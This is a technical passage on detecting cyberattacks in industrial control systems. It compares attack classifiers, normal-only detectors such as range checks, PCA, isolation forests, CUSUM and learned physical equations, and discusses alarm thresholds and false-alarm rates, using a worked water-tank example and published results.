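On the example tank, normal readings lie between 40 and 80 cm, and the only attack in the training data, attack A, gives a reading of 120 cm. A decision tree can separate the two with one threshold. If it learns to label any level above 80 cm as an attack, it catches attack A but misses attacks B and C, whose readings stay within the normal range.

The tree also passes a constant false reading of 0 cm, although the tank never reports less than 40 cm in normal operation. Such a reading would keep the pump running until the tank overflowed. The threshold of 80 cm is partly luck, because any value between 80 and 120 cm fits the training data equally well. Many programs choose the midpoint, 100 cm, which would let a false reading of 95 cm pass too.

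Another feature could be the size of the level's change over the last minute. This is always 1 cm in normal operation and zero during attack A once the false reading has settled. A tree could therefore learn that a change below 0.5 cm means an attack.

| | Level (cm) | Change in a minute (cm) | Tree using level | Tree using change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 40 to 80 | 1 | No alarm | No alarm |
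| Attack A | 120 | 0 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Attack B | 60 | 0 | No alarm | Alarm |
| Attack C | 40 to 80 | 0.9 or 1.1 | No alarm | No alarm |
| False reading of zero | 0 | 0 | No alarm | Alarm |

Both trees fit the settled training data perfectly, so they have the same loss, and training does not favour the one that catches attack B. A random forest that considers one randomly chosen feature per question would contain both kinds of tree in roughly equal numbers. About half the trees would vote for an alarm during attack B, so the score would be near 0.5 and a few votes would decide whether the alarm was raised. No tree in the forest would catch attack C, because the training data did not require a threshold between 1 and 1.1.

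*Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System for Cyber-Physical System Security* (Colelli, Magri and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparable experiment on a simulated tank with a pump and a valve. The attacker intercepted sensor readings and changed them by a fixed percentage. The researchers trained three random forests, each on 500 normal samples and 500 attack samples. The attacks changed readings by 1% in the first training set, 10% in the second and 20% in the third. The researchers then tested all three forests on the same 500 normal samples and 500 attack samples, with 100 attack samples each at 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The false positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

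| Change in the training attacks | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.2% | 70.9% | 34% |
| 10% | 71.2% | 89.4% | 8% |
| 20% | 49.6% | 100% | 0% |

The normal data were the same each time, so only the attack examples changed the boundary. When the examples are far from normal operation, there is a wide gap between them and the normal data, and the forest classifies most of that gap as normal. Examples close to normal operation move the boundary inwards, so the forest catches more attacks but also classifies some normal data as attacks. The test attacks all altered readings in the same way and differed only in size, yet the forest trained on the largest changes missed half of the attack samples.

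### Far from all the training data

A tree gives every reading in a group the same score, and its outermost groups extend without limit beyond the training data, so a reading of 1,000 cm gets the same score as one of 120 cm. The scikit-learn documentation gives this as the reason trees extrapolate poorly.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks generally become highly confident on inputs far from their training data. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. If all the features of an observation keep growing in proportion, the observation eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the output for one class outgrows the others, and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. The theorem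 doesn't establish which class that will be. Adding an option to reject uncertain cases does not help with these inputs, because the network is confident about them.

The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit. A real level sensor has a fixed range, but a forged packet can contain a value outside it. In a public dataset from a small gas pipeline, Kus and colleagues found false pressure readings as high as 6.9 × 10³¹.

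Networks may behave differently under milder changes. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on data increasingly unlike their training data. The outputs often drifted towards a constant close to the best guess that ignores the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in training. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's built-in constants dominate the result. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to mislead the network.

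The experiments did not include sensor data. If such data behave the same way, a classifier trained on SWaT, where 6% of samples are attacks, would give very unfamiliar observations a score near 0.06, which would not raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. An engineer could detect these observations by lowering the threshold to, say, 0.03, provided that ordinary operation scores well below that. Training on balanced classes would instead move their score to around 0.5. Neither adjustment would help with attack B or C, because their readings are close to the training data.

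### When a classifier does catch a new attack

A classifier can detect a new attack if it shares the feature that gives away an attack in the training data. In the previous section's SWaT example, training on altered control programs prepared a classifier to detect network attacks because both had the same physical effects. The gas pipeline dataset, which contains 35 types of attack in seven categories, offers more examples. Kus and colleagues trained three classifiers on it (a random forest, a support vector machine and an LSTM), leaving out some types or whole categories of attack.

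Two of the attack categories use function codes that never occur in the pipeline's normal traffic. A function code is the number in a message that tells a device which operation to perform. When one of these categories was left out of training, the random forest and the LSTM still recognised nearly all of its messages, presumably because they had learned from the other category which codes are abnormal. The support vector machine recognised only about half. Training on one attack that altered a set point helped the classifiers recognise another that altered the same value, but not attacks on other parameters.

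Training on one type of false pressure reading can help a classifier detect another type without the reverse being true. Two of the attack types send absurd values, such as zero or the enormous number above, while a third mostly sends plausible ones such as 7.52. Classifiers trained on the absurd values largely missed the plausible ones, but the random forest trained only on the plausible values also caught many of the absurd ones. Colelli and colleagues' forests fit the same pattern, since they learned more from examples close to normal operation than from those far from it. An engineer who can stage only a few attacks should therefore include subtle ones and accept that they will cause some false alarms.

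A classifier may also catch a new attack when normal operation is so regular that any deviation stands out. In the pipeline's normal traffic, the address field always contains 4, and an attacker scanning for devices tries other addresses, such as 0 and 9. A decision tree trained on both of these will learn to allow only values around 4. A tree trained only on address 9 may learn that anything above 6.5 is an attack, and so accept address 0 as normal. Regular data make a tight boundary possible, but minimizing the training loss requires one only when the training attacks surround the normal values.

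Human categories of attacks are a poor guide to which attacks a classifier will treat as similar. Kus and colleagues found that classifiers often did not treat attacks as similar when the dataset's creators had grouped them together, and that the three classifiers differed in which attacks they treated as similar. The random forest, which was generally the most accurate on known attacks, tended to fit them most narrowly. For one category, its recall fell from 97.8% to 2.2% when that category was left out of training.

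### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued in *Outside the Closed World*, a paper about intrusion detection on ordinary computer networks, that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble past examples than things that resemble none. A spam filter works well because it trains on many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and it only has to learn enough to tell them apart. Someone looking for new attacks has, by definition, no examples of them. Using a classifier to find them would mean assuming that its training data cover every kind of case it will meet, which the field calls a closed world.

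The density ratio makes this argument precise, at least for attack classifiers. Wilkie and colleagues make a similar point about the cross-entropy loss, which relies on new attacks being related to the features in the same way as known ones. To address this, they propose a loss that treats normal and attack data asymmetrically.

Sommer and Paxson's argument is also a problem for normal-only detectors. With no attack examples to compare against, such a detector needs a nearly perfect model of normal operation, which they considered unrealistic for office and internet traffic because it varies so much. One could reply that industrial traffic is far more regular, so an adequate model may be achievable there.

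Kus and colleagues tested this reply on three classifiers, and it mostly failed. Although the pipeline's traffic was regular, the classifiers behaved largely as if they had memorised signatures of the attacks in their training data. The test covered only these classifiers and one dataset, but the result is what one would expect from the training loss. Regular normal data are easy to separate from known attacks, so the loss approaches zero early, and further training does little to make the classifier learn what else is regular about the normal data.

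The reply is stronger for normal-only detectors, though it depends on which part of the data is regular. Function codes and addresses take only a few values, so a list of permitted values would catch any new one without machine learning. Physical readings are less regular, as Turrin and colleagues showed by comparing SWaT's recordings. On control data from a power grid, *Data4Cyber* (2026) reports that the simple normal-only detectors with recall near 100% also flagged 63% to 64% of normal samples. An isolation forest flagged only 10% of normal samples but caught only 37% of attack samples. Operators therefore need to measure regularity at each plant, separately for messages and physical readings, before relying on it.

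## Training a detector on normal operation alone

A normal-only detector learns where normal data lie and raises an alarm when a new observation is too far from them. For the pressure sensor that normally reads around 10 bar, it gives false readings of 0 and 20 bar equally high anomaly scores, whereas the classifier in the previous section caught only the reading of 20 bar.

These methods define a departure from normal operation differently. A range check compares a reading with past extremes, while a forecasting model compares it with the value predicted from earlier readings. Each method misses some attacks, including some that another detector trained only on normal operation would catch.

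### The smallest region that holds normal data

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, state the shared aim formally. For a chosen false positive rate α, the detector should accept every observation inside a region C and flag everything outside it, where

C = the region of smallest volume with P(C) ≥ 1 − α

and P(C) is the probability that a normal observation falls inside. If the pressure readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bar, the smallest region for α = 5% runs from 8.04 to 11.96 bar. The region from 8.36 bar upwards also holds 95% of normal readings, but it has no upper end, so a false reading of 20 bar would pass. Requiring the smallest volume rules out such loose boundaries.

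The same region consists of all points where the density of normal data exceeds a cut-off τ. An engineer could estimate the density everywhere and flag the points where it is low. Ruff and colleagues warn that the amount of data this takes grows exponentially with the number of variables. SWaT has 51 variables. Most practical methods instead look for the boundary directly, or for some simpler structure in the data.

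### Every normal-only detector assumes something about attacks

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved that minimising volume amounts to ordinary classification against an assumed background, so it still relies on an assumption about attacks.

Suppose a classifier must separate normal data from samples of a background distribution chosen by the engineer. Let h(x) be the density of normal data divided by the background density at x, and let s be the share of normal samples in the training set. By Bayes' rule, as in the previous section, an ideal classifier labels x normal exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. If the engineer sets s to 1/(1 + τ), the condition becomes h(x) > τ, so the classifier accepts the region where normal data are more than τ times as dense as the background. With a flat background, as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' result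 on uniform noise, this is the smallest-volume region.

A normal-only detector therefore behaves like a classifier trained against imagined attacks, and the background describes where the engineer expects those attacks. Steinwart and colleagues note that many popular methods assume a flat background without stating it. Whether a background is flat depends on the scale. Attacks spread evenly over flow rates are not spread evenly over the logarithms of those rates, so two engineers who record the same flow on different scales can get different "smallest" regions. The choice of variables matters even more, since attack B on the example tank lies outside the normal region only if the variables include the change in level.

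The theorem also justifies the old method of generating artificial background samples, labelling them as attacks and training any classifier to separate them from normal samples. This works poorly with many variables. If normal operation covered half the range of each of SWaT's 51 variables, the chance of a random background sample falling within all 51 normal ranges would be about one in two quadrillion. Nearly all the artificial samples would be far from normal operation, and Colelli and colleagues' forests showed that distant examples leave the boundary around normal operation loose.

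For someone who has to judge detectors without any recorded attacks, the more useful consequence may be a test measure. Steinwart and colleagues' classification error is

error = (false positive rate + τ × share of the background accepted) / (1 + τ)

Both parts can be measured using only normal data and artificial samples. If two detectors each flag 1% of normal data, but one accepts 5% of the artificial samples as normal and the other accepts 20%, the first has the tighter boundary. Whether it also catches more real attacks depends on how well the artificial samples resemble them.

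### Rules for one variable at a time

The simplest normal-only detector stores the lowest and highest training value of each variable and flags anything outside. A recording may not contain the most extreme normal values, so Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, widened the range by half its length at each end:

lower limit = min − (max − min)/2

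upper limit = max + (max − min)/2

On the example tank, normal levels from 40 to 80 cm give limits of 20 and 100 cm. The check catches attack A at 120 cm and the constant false reading of 0 cm that the decision tree on levels missed. It misses attacks B and C, as well as a false reading of 95 cm.

The range check is one of four detectors that make up SIMPLE. Gradient applies the same kind of limits to the change between consecutive readings, Steadytime to how long a variable keeps the same value, and Histogram to how often each value occurs in a window about as long as one process cycle. Steadytime and Histogram cover only variables with at most ten distinct values, such as pump and valve states, because noisy sensor readings rarely repeat exactly.

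Gradient misses attacks B and C on the tank. Normal changes of −1 and 1 cm a minute give limits of −2 and 2, and the reported level's changes stay well within those limits during both attacks. Steadytime does better because it monitors how long the pump runs and rests. Suppose each run and each rest normally lasts 38 to 42 minutes, which gives limits of 36 and 44 minutes. Attack B keeps the pump running. If it freezes the reading at 60 cm, when the pump has already run for 20 minutes, the alarm comes about 24 minutes later, with the water at 84 cm. During attack C, the reported level takes 44.4 minutes to fall from 80 to 40 cm, so the pump's rest just exceeds the limit. If normal rests varied by one more minute in each direction, Steadytime would miss attack C.

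### Relations between variables

Many attacks leave each variable within its usual range but disturb the relations between variables. Principal component analysis (PCA) captures the linear relations. After subtracting each variable's mean, it finds the d directions along which the normal data vary most, and stores them as the rows of a matrix W. The anomaly score of an observation x is the squared distance between x and its projection onto those directions:

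score(x) = ‖x − WᵀWx‖²

If the tank had two level sensors that always agreed in normal operation, their readings would vary around the mean of 60 cm only along the line where both are equal, so PCA would need only one direction. Readings of 70 and 50 cm are individually normal, but they differ from the mean by 10 and −10 cm, at right angles to the line, so they would get a score of 200. Readings of 120 cm on both sensors are on the line, so they would get a score of zero. PCA with this score therefore works well alongside a range check but is a poor replacement for one.

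A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a curved boundary around the normal data. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proposed it as a way to find a simple region that a normal observation leaves with at most a chosen probability. In the notation of Ruff and colleagues, training on n observations solves

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

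Here φ maps each observation into a space where a flat boundary, given by w and ρ, corresponds to a curved one in the original variables. The ξᵢ let some training observations fall outside, at a cost. The parameter ν caps their share, so it roughly sets the false positive rate. With the usual Gaussian kernel, the trained detector has the score

score(x) = ρ − Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

and raises an alarm when this is positive. Each training observation with a positive weight aᵢ contributes a bump around itself, and the detector flags places where the bumps add up to less than ρ. The parameter γ controls their width. Very narrow bumps make the detector flag anything that is not almost identical to a training observation, and very wide ones fill in gaps where an attack might fall.

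The isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, introduced, builds no model of normal operation. It makes many trees, each from a small random sample of the data. At every step, the algorithm picks a variable at random and cuts the data at a random value between that variable's lowest and highest, until each observation is alone. Unusual observations tend to need fewer cuts. If an observation takes h cuts on average, its score is

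score(x) = 2^(−h/c)

where c is the average expected for the sample size, about 10.2 for 256 observations. One that takes 4 cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that the method is effective at detecting isolated points within the sample. A detector trained only on normal operation has no attacks in its sample, so all the cuts lie inside the normal range. A level of 120 cm therefore follows the same path through every tree as the highest normal level and gets the same score. A threshold low enough to flag 120 cm also flags readings near 80 cm. This may partly explain why Ozbek and colleagues' isolation forest missed 42% of SWaT's attack samples even after clean training. The method suits unsorted data that may contain attacks better than it suits clean recordings.

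An autoencoder can learn curved relations as well as straight ones. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder e compresses an observation into a few numbers, and the decoder d tries to restore the observation from them. Training minimises the average squared error on normal data, and the same error later acts as the anomaly score:

score(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

If an autoencoder's networks are linear, the best solution is PCA. *From Patterns to Threats* (Ogunsusi, 2023) trained an autoencoder on 1.1 million normal observations of network traffic, compressing the 38 measurements in each to six numbers. Using a threshold chosen with the help of labelled attacks, it caught 73% of attack samples and wrongly flagged 1.1% of normal ones. Reconstruction error reveals attacks only if the autoencoder reconstructs them badly, and training does not ensure this. A flexible autoencoder may also accurately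 reconstruct kinds of observation it was not trained on, and the better it does so, the less its error helps to detect attacks.

### Forecasts and residuals

A forecasting model uses the previous readings and commands to predict the next reading. The difference between the measured and the predicted value is called the residual. For the example tank, the forecast is the previous level plus 1 cm if the pump is on and minus 1 cm if it is off:

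residual = reading − (previous reading ± 1)

Suppose normal residuals average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. During attack B, the model predicts 61 cm, but the reading stays at 60 cm. The residual is −1 cm, or five standard deviations, and it recurs every minute, so even a detector that checks each residual separately will catch the attack at once. Attack C shifts the residual by only 0.1 cm, or half a standard deviation, which is too little to detect from a single reading.

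Small errors in the same direction do add up. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S of the residuals r, subtracts a small allowance at each step and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − 0.05)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds 2 cm. If the first three residuals are 0.30, −0.10 and 0.25 cm, S is 0.25, then 0.10, then 0.30 cm. In normal operation, the allowance pulls S back towards zero. During attack C, S grows by 0.05 cm a minute on average. At that rate it would reach the limit in 40 minutes, but random fluctuations shorten the average to 37 minutes, according to a standard approximation. By then the reading is 3.7 cm too high, and the tank is still far from running empty.

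The same approximation gives one false alarm about every 2,070 minutes, or 35 hours, if the residuals are independent and follow a bell curve. A detector that judges single residuals would need a limit of 0.66 cm to raise false alarms at the same rate. It would then take about 390 minutes on average to catch attack C, by which time the tank would be almost empty. The engineer has to add a second sum for negative residuals to catch errors in the other direction, and this halves the time between false alarms. The table assumes that both forecast detectors cover both directions.

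| Detector | A: constant 120 cm | B: frozen at 60 cm | C: slow drift | Constant 0 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | At once | Missed | Missed | At once |
| Steadytime on the pump | Within 44 minutes | 24 minutes | Within about 2 hours | Within 44 minutes |
| Forecast, single residuals | At once | At once | About 390 minutes | At once |
| Forecast, cumulative sum | At once | 3 minutes | About 37 minutes | At once |

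The figures for the cumulative sum hold only while the forecast stays correct. Suppose customers draw a constant 1 cm a minute and the pump supplies 2 cm a minute. If demand drops by 5%, the level rises by 1.05 cm a minute with the pump on and falls by 0.95 cm a minute with it off. The average residual becomes 0.05 cm, which cancels the allowance, and a false alarm occurs about every two hours. If demand drops by 10%, the readings look exactly like those of attack C, so no threshold can separate the two cases, but a flow meter on the outlet could.

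Real plants need forecasts for many variables at once. Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, fitted a linear model to SWaT, with 12 hidden quantities x that summarise the plant's state:

x̂ₜ = A x̂ₜ₋₁ + B uₜ₋₁, and rₜ = yₜ − C x̂ₜ

Here u holds the commands and y the sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C come from attack-free data, and after each step a Kalman filter uses the residual to correct the estimated state. Instead of adding up residuals, the detector compares the last 60 of them with their normal distribution. For a single sensor with normal standard deviation σ, and with mean m and standard deviation v in the window, the score is

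D = ½ [v²/σ² − 1 + m²/σ² − ln(v²/σ²)]

On the tank, D rises to about 0.125 once attack C fills the window, while only about 1% of normal windows exceed 0.08. D also rises when the residuals become more or less variable than usual. With several sensors, the full formula includes the correlations between their residuals, so D can rise even when an attack leaves each sensor's average unchanged.

### Learned physical rules

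Engineers can write forecasting equations from their knowledge of a plant, but this takes a lot of work. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) mentions a group of experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board who failed to derive a model of SWaT after months of trying. The paper introduces GeCo, a detector that searches for the equations automatically. For each variable, it predicts the next value as a multiple of the current one plus a term that depends on up to three other variables. It tries every combination of variables in two templates, a weighted sum and a product, fits the coefficients by least squares and keeps the equation with the lowest squared error.

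For one SWaT tank, the search found

next level = 1.0 × level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

This equation is close to the physical law. A tank's level changes by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area, so the two flow coefficients should have the same size. They differ by less than 3%. An engineer who knows the plant can check or correct the equation, which is hardly possible with a neural network's weights. Because the equation includes the outflow, a change in customers' demand would not disturb the forecast as it does on the example tank.

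GeCo applies a CUSUM to the absolute residual of each variable. Its allowance is the average absolute residual in training plus one standard deviation, and its limit is a multiple of the highest total reached in training. Because it ignores the residual's sign, GeCo would probably miss attack C on the example tank. The average absolute residual there is 0.16 cm in normal operation, and the allowance would be 0.28 cm. Attack C raises the average only to 0.18 cm, so the total would stay near zero. GeCo did detect an attack that raised a SWaT level reading by 1 mm a second, but the residuals in that case were clearly larger than usual. For slow drifts, a CUSUM that keeps the sign seems the better choice.

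GeCo's exhaustive search is slow on large plants. On a server with 128 processor threads, training took 15 hours for SWaT and 47 days for WADI, which has more than twice as many variables. Engineers could shorten the search by telling GeCo which variables belong to the same part of the plant, but this might exclude a relation they had not thought of.

### Whether complexity is needed

Wolsing and colleagues designed SIMPLE to test whether the complexity of existing detectors is justified. They reviewed 70 normal-only detectors for SWaT, WADI and HAI, 63% of them based on neural networks, and found none that used simple checks alone. On SWaT, SIMPLE's range check alone caught 23 of 36 attacks, and its four checks together caught 27. Twelve complex detectors whose papers list the attacks they caught detected between 13 and 32, with an average of 25.0. SIMPLE caught every attack that all twelve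 caught.

An attack counts as caught in this comparison if any alarm overlaps it, however briefly. Gradient caught 25 attacks but flagged less than 1% of the attack samples, because a falsified reading often jumps only when the attack starts and ends. The comparison also somewhat overstates SIMPLE's performance, because the researchers left out seven of SWaT's 51 variables after seeing that their normal patterns had changed since training. An engineer setting up a detector can't know about such changes in advance.

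In the GeCo paper, Wolsing and colleagues used four datasets to test both detectors and a neural network that forecasts the next readings. The fourth dataset, BATADAL, contains hourly readings from a municipal water network. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks caught, then the number of false alarms.

| Dataset | SIMPLE | GeCo | Neural forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 36 attacks | 75%, 18 | 86%, 4 | 75%, 36 |
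| WADI, 14 attacks | 64%, 8 | 79%, 0 | 64%, 7 |
| HAI, 50 attacks | 88%, 4 | 90%, 8 | 26%, 14 |
| BATADAL, 14 attacks | 71%, 4 | 100%, 0 | 14%, 1 |

GeCo caught the most attacks on all four datasets, and on three of them it also raised fewer false alarms than SIMPLE. Relations between variables therefore seem worth learning, even if neural networks are not needed to learn them. The neural forecaster's results on HAI and BATADAL are weaker evidence, because its designers built it for SWaT and others had to adapt it. GeCo also had an advantage over SIMPLE, because the researchers tuned two of its parameters for each dataset and SIMPLE has none to tune.

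GeCo also caught more attacks than rules written by human experts. The researchers collected 63 hand-written rules for SWaT, for example that an open valve implies a flow behind it, and kept 33 after removing duplicates and rules that caused many false alarms. These caught 53% of the attacks with three false alarms, while GeCo caught 86% with four. GeCo's alarms were also fairly easy to interpret. Six engineers each examined alarms from three SWaT attacks, and misread only one of the 18 cases. They had more difficulty with a false alarm, which three of the six recognised as false.

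A newer comparison by Kreso and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their linear model had an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, against 0.825 and 0.602 for TranAD, a detector based on the transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models. Those margins are too narrow to show that linear models detect more attacks. But the linear model took 0.12 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, against 75 for TranAD, which matters if the detector has to run on a plant's modest hardware. PCA, which judges each moment separately, scored only 0.651 on SWaT and 0.395 on WADI, so detectors do appear to need some information about how readings change over time.

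All these results depend on the attacks in the datasets. Many of SWaT's attacks push a reading far outside its normal range, freeze it or make it jump, and these patterns inspired SIMPLE's four checks. Wolsing and colleagues leave open whether simple checks are good enough in general or the recorded attacks are too easy. Until someone tests the detectors on subtler attacks, the evidence supports starting with simple checks and learned physical equations, and adding a neural network only if it catches something at the plant that those methods miss.

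### Attacks that normal-only detectors cannot detect

Every detector in this section relies on attacks changing its measurements in ways that normal operation does not. On a fourth water dataset, WDT, SIMPLE caught only 22% of the attacks and three complex detectors caught between 4% and 18%. Wolsing and colleagues found that one cause was network scanning, which doesn't affect the physical process and so doesn't change tank levels or pump states. A detector that monitors network traffic could detect a scan.

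Other attacks do affect the process, but where no sensor measures the effect. For example, level and flow readings can't reveal that someone has changed the chemical content of the water. An attacker may also falsify the readings that would reveal the attack. This is harder when a detector checks many relations between variables instead of checking each variable separately. In GeCo's equations for SWaT, most variables depend on one another directly or through others, so an attacker would have to falsify nearly all of them consistently.

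Finally, the change may be smaller than the normal variation. Kreso and colleagues attribute part of their low recall on WADI to three attacks whose errors were below one standard deviation of the normal noise, and consider this a fundamental limit for any detector trained without attacks. That seems too strong if the errors accumulate over time. Attack C shifts each residual by half a standard deviation, and the cumulative sum still detects it in 37 minutes. Kreso and colleagues are probably right about brief changes of that size.

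Attack classifiers also cannot detect an attack that produces the same measurements as normal operation. The density ratio between the two is then 1 everywhere, so more labelled examples do not help. An engineer can only fix this by adding a measurement that the attack would disturb, preferably from a sensor on a separate network.

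## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

Any alarm threshold is a compromise between missed attacks and false alarms. Many researchers tune it on labelled attacks (see the next section), but operators without labelled attacks have to set it using only recordings of normal operation.

### A threshold from normal data

The engineer trains the detector on the earlier part of a recording of normal operation and holds back the rest. The engineer then chooses a tolerable false positive rate and scores every held-back sample with the detector. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the 99.9th percentile of those scores, which one held-back sample in 1,000 exceeds.

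Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, trained neural forecasters on 80% of the normal data from each of three processes and set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of the error on the other 20%. At one decision a second, this threshold would flag about 43 seconds of normal operation a day. For two simpler statistical detectors, they used the 99.5th percentile because the stricter threshold caught very few attacks, which a plant without attack data could not have discovered.

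The held-back data matter because a detector usually fits its training data better than new data, so its scores on the training data are too low and a threshold based on them gives more false alarms than intended. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, set the thresholds of 11 detectors on training data and lists this as a limitation, noting that the bias is unknown and may differ between types of detector. He suggests holding back blocks of time instead. Holding back randomly chosen seconds would not work, because the nearly identical seconds next to them would remain in the training data.

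The block also has to be long. An 80/20 split of SWaT's seven-day recording leaves only 1.4 days for it. If false alarms occur at random, 1.4 days with no false alarms can rule out only rates above about two a day, at 95% confidence. To show that false alarms occur less than once a month, an engineer needs about three months without any.

Finally, the engineer should check the threshold on later recordings. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, did this for five normal-only detectors on SWaT. They scored all five by the distance of the residuals from their normal average, scaled by their normal variation. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores should have flagged about 1% of later normal data. It flagged 1.3% for GeCo, but between 78% and 80% for the other four. Using training scores may explain some of that gap, but Turrin and colleagues' comparison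 of the recordings showed that the plant's behaviour had also changed.

### From a rate to a number of alarms

Even when the threshold works as intended, a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so a false positive rate of 1% gives 864 false alarms a day. If the plant has one ten-minute attack a year and the detector has a recall of 90%, the detector flags 540 attack seconds and about 315,000 normal seconds over the year, so about 0.17% of the flagged seconds belong to an attack.

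In general, if π is the share of seconds under attack, R the recall and F the false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are real = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of flagged seconds that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 864 | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 0.9 | 63% |

Raising recall to 100% would improve the first row only from 0.17% to 0.19%. Axelsson made this argument for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that affect ten records each, so π is 0.002%, almost the same as in the plant example. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, 66% of alarms are real with perfect recall, and 58% are still real with 70% recall. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness far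 more than recall does.

The argument applies equally to attack classifiers and normal-only detectors. It also means that a false positive rate is of little use without knowing how often the detector makes a decision. Blakely's detectors mostly make one every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a 1% false positive rate produces about 29 false alarms a day and a 0.1% rate produces about three.

### Episodes and persistence

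Operators respond to episodes, or runs of consecutive flagged seconds, which the software can present as single alarms. The 864 flagged seconds form about 14 episodes a day if they come in one-minute runs, but about 855 if they are scattered at random. The false positive rate is 1% in both cases, so the engineer also needs to count episodes on the held-back recording.

Grouping flagged seconds into episodes reduces the workload, but it makes each alarm less likely to be real. The attack's 540 flagged seconds merge into one episode, while the one-minute bouts produce more than 5,000 false episodes a year, so the share of real alarms falls from 0.17% to about 0.02%.

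Examining alarms as episodes can also show that some apparent false alarms were related to real attacks. In *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019), the model for SWaT's first stage produced seven independent false positives. Four were reactions to attacks on other stages, two were long tails after an attack, and one was unrelated to any attack.

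Requiring several flagged decisions in a row can also reduce false alarms. If normal seconds exceed the threshold independently 1% of the time, three in a row occur only about once every 12 days. But a three-second rule would not remove any of the one-minute bouts, and a rule strict enough to remove them would delay every true alarm by about a minute. On the example tank, which reports once a minute, a forecast detector catches attack B immediately. If it had to flag ten readings in a row, the alarm would come nine minutes later, with the water 9 cm higher.

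The delay is much longer for attacks that the detector flags only occasionally. If it has a 90% chance of flagging each second of an attack, independently of the others, it takes less than four seconds on average to produce three flags in a row. At 10%, it takes more than 18 minutes on average, so a ten-minute attack would probably end first. SIMPLE's Gradient check, which catches attacks mainly by the jump at their start or end, would lose many of its detections if consecutive flags were required. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) also warns about suppressing one-off true alarms on robots.

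### How many alarms operators can handle

The process industries have guidelines on alarm rates. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* summarises the 1999 guidelines from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. The goal is less than one alarm every ten minutes, while two in that time are manageable and five are probably too many. The magazine Chemical Engineering gives a long-term maximum of 12 new alarms an hour per operator, citing EEMUA and two later standards.

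If the 864 false alarms were scattered over the day, they would average six every ten minutes, which is too many even without ordinary process alarms. Operators also have little spare capacity. A study of 37 operator consoles found that they already averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation.

These limits are probably too generous for attack detectors. An operator usually knows what to do when a tank's high-level alarm sounds, but has to investigate an unexplained deviation first. If each investigation took half an hour, 12 alarms an hour would occupy six people full-time. Three alarms a day would take an hour and a half, which seems feasible, though Blakely leaves the acceptable number to each site.

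Staff also have to believe the alarms. Axelsson cites research on plant control suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Only the last row of the table above has fewer than half its alarms false. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 14 of 20 security analysts agreed that their tools often produce false positives. These analysts worked mainly with computer networks, but three of the seven control-system practitioners surveyed by Fung and colleagues also complained of false alarms, including "wild goose chases".

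In interviews with 21 practitioners, Alahmadi and colleagues found that many supposed false positives were what analysts call benign triggers, alarms that correctly detect activity the organisation has a legitimate reason for. Many of the alarms a normal-only detector raises during maintenance are of this kind. A better model of the process would not remove them, but linking the detector to the plant's work orders could explain them.

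### Drift and retraining

A threshold that works when it is set may fail a few months later because normal operation has changed. On the example tank, a 5% drop in demand was enough to cause a false alarm about every two hours. Maintenance can have a similar effect for a few hours, and a new set point can have a permanent one.

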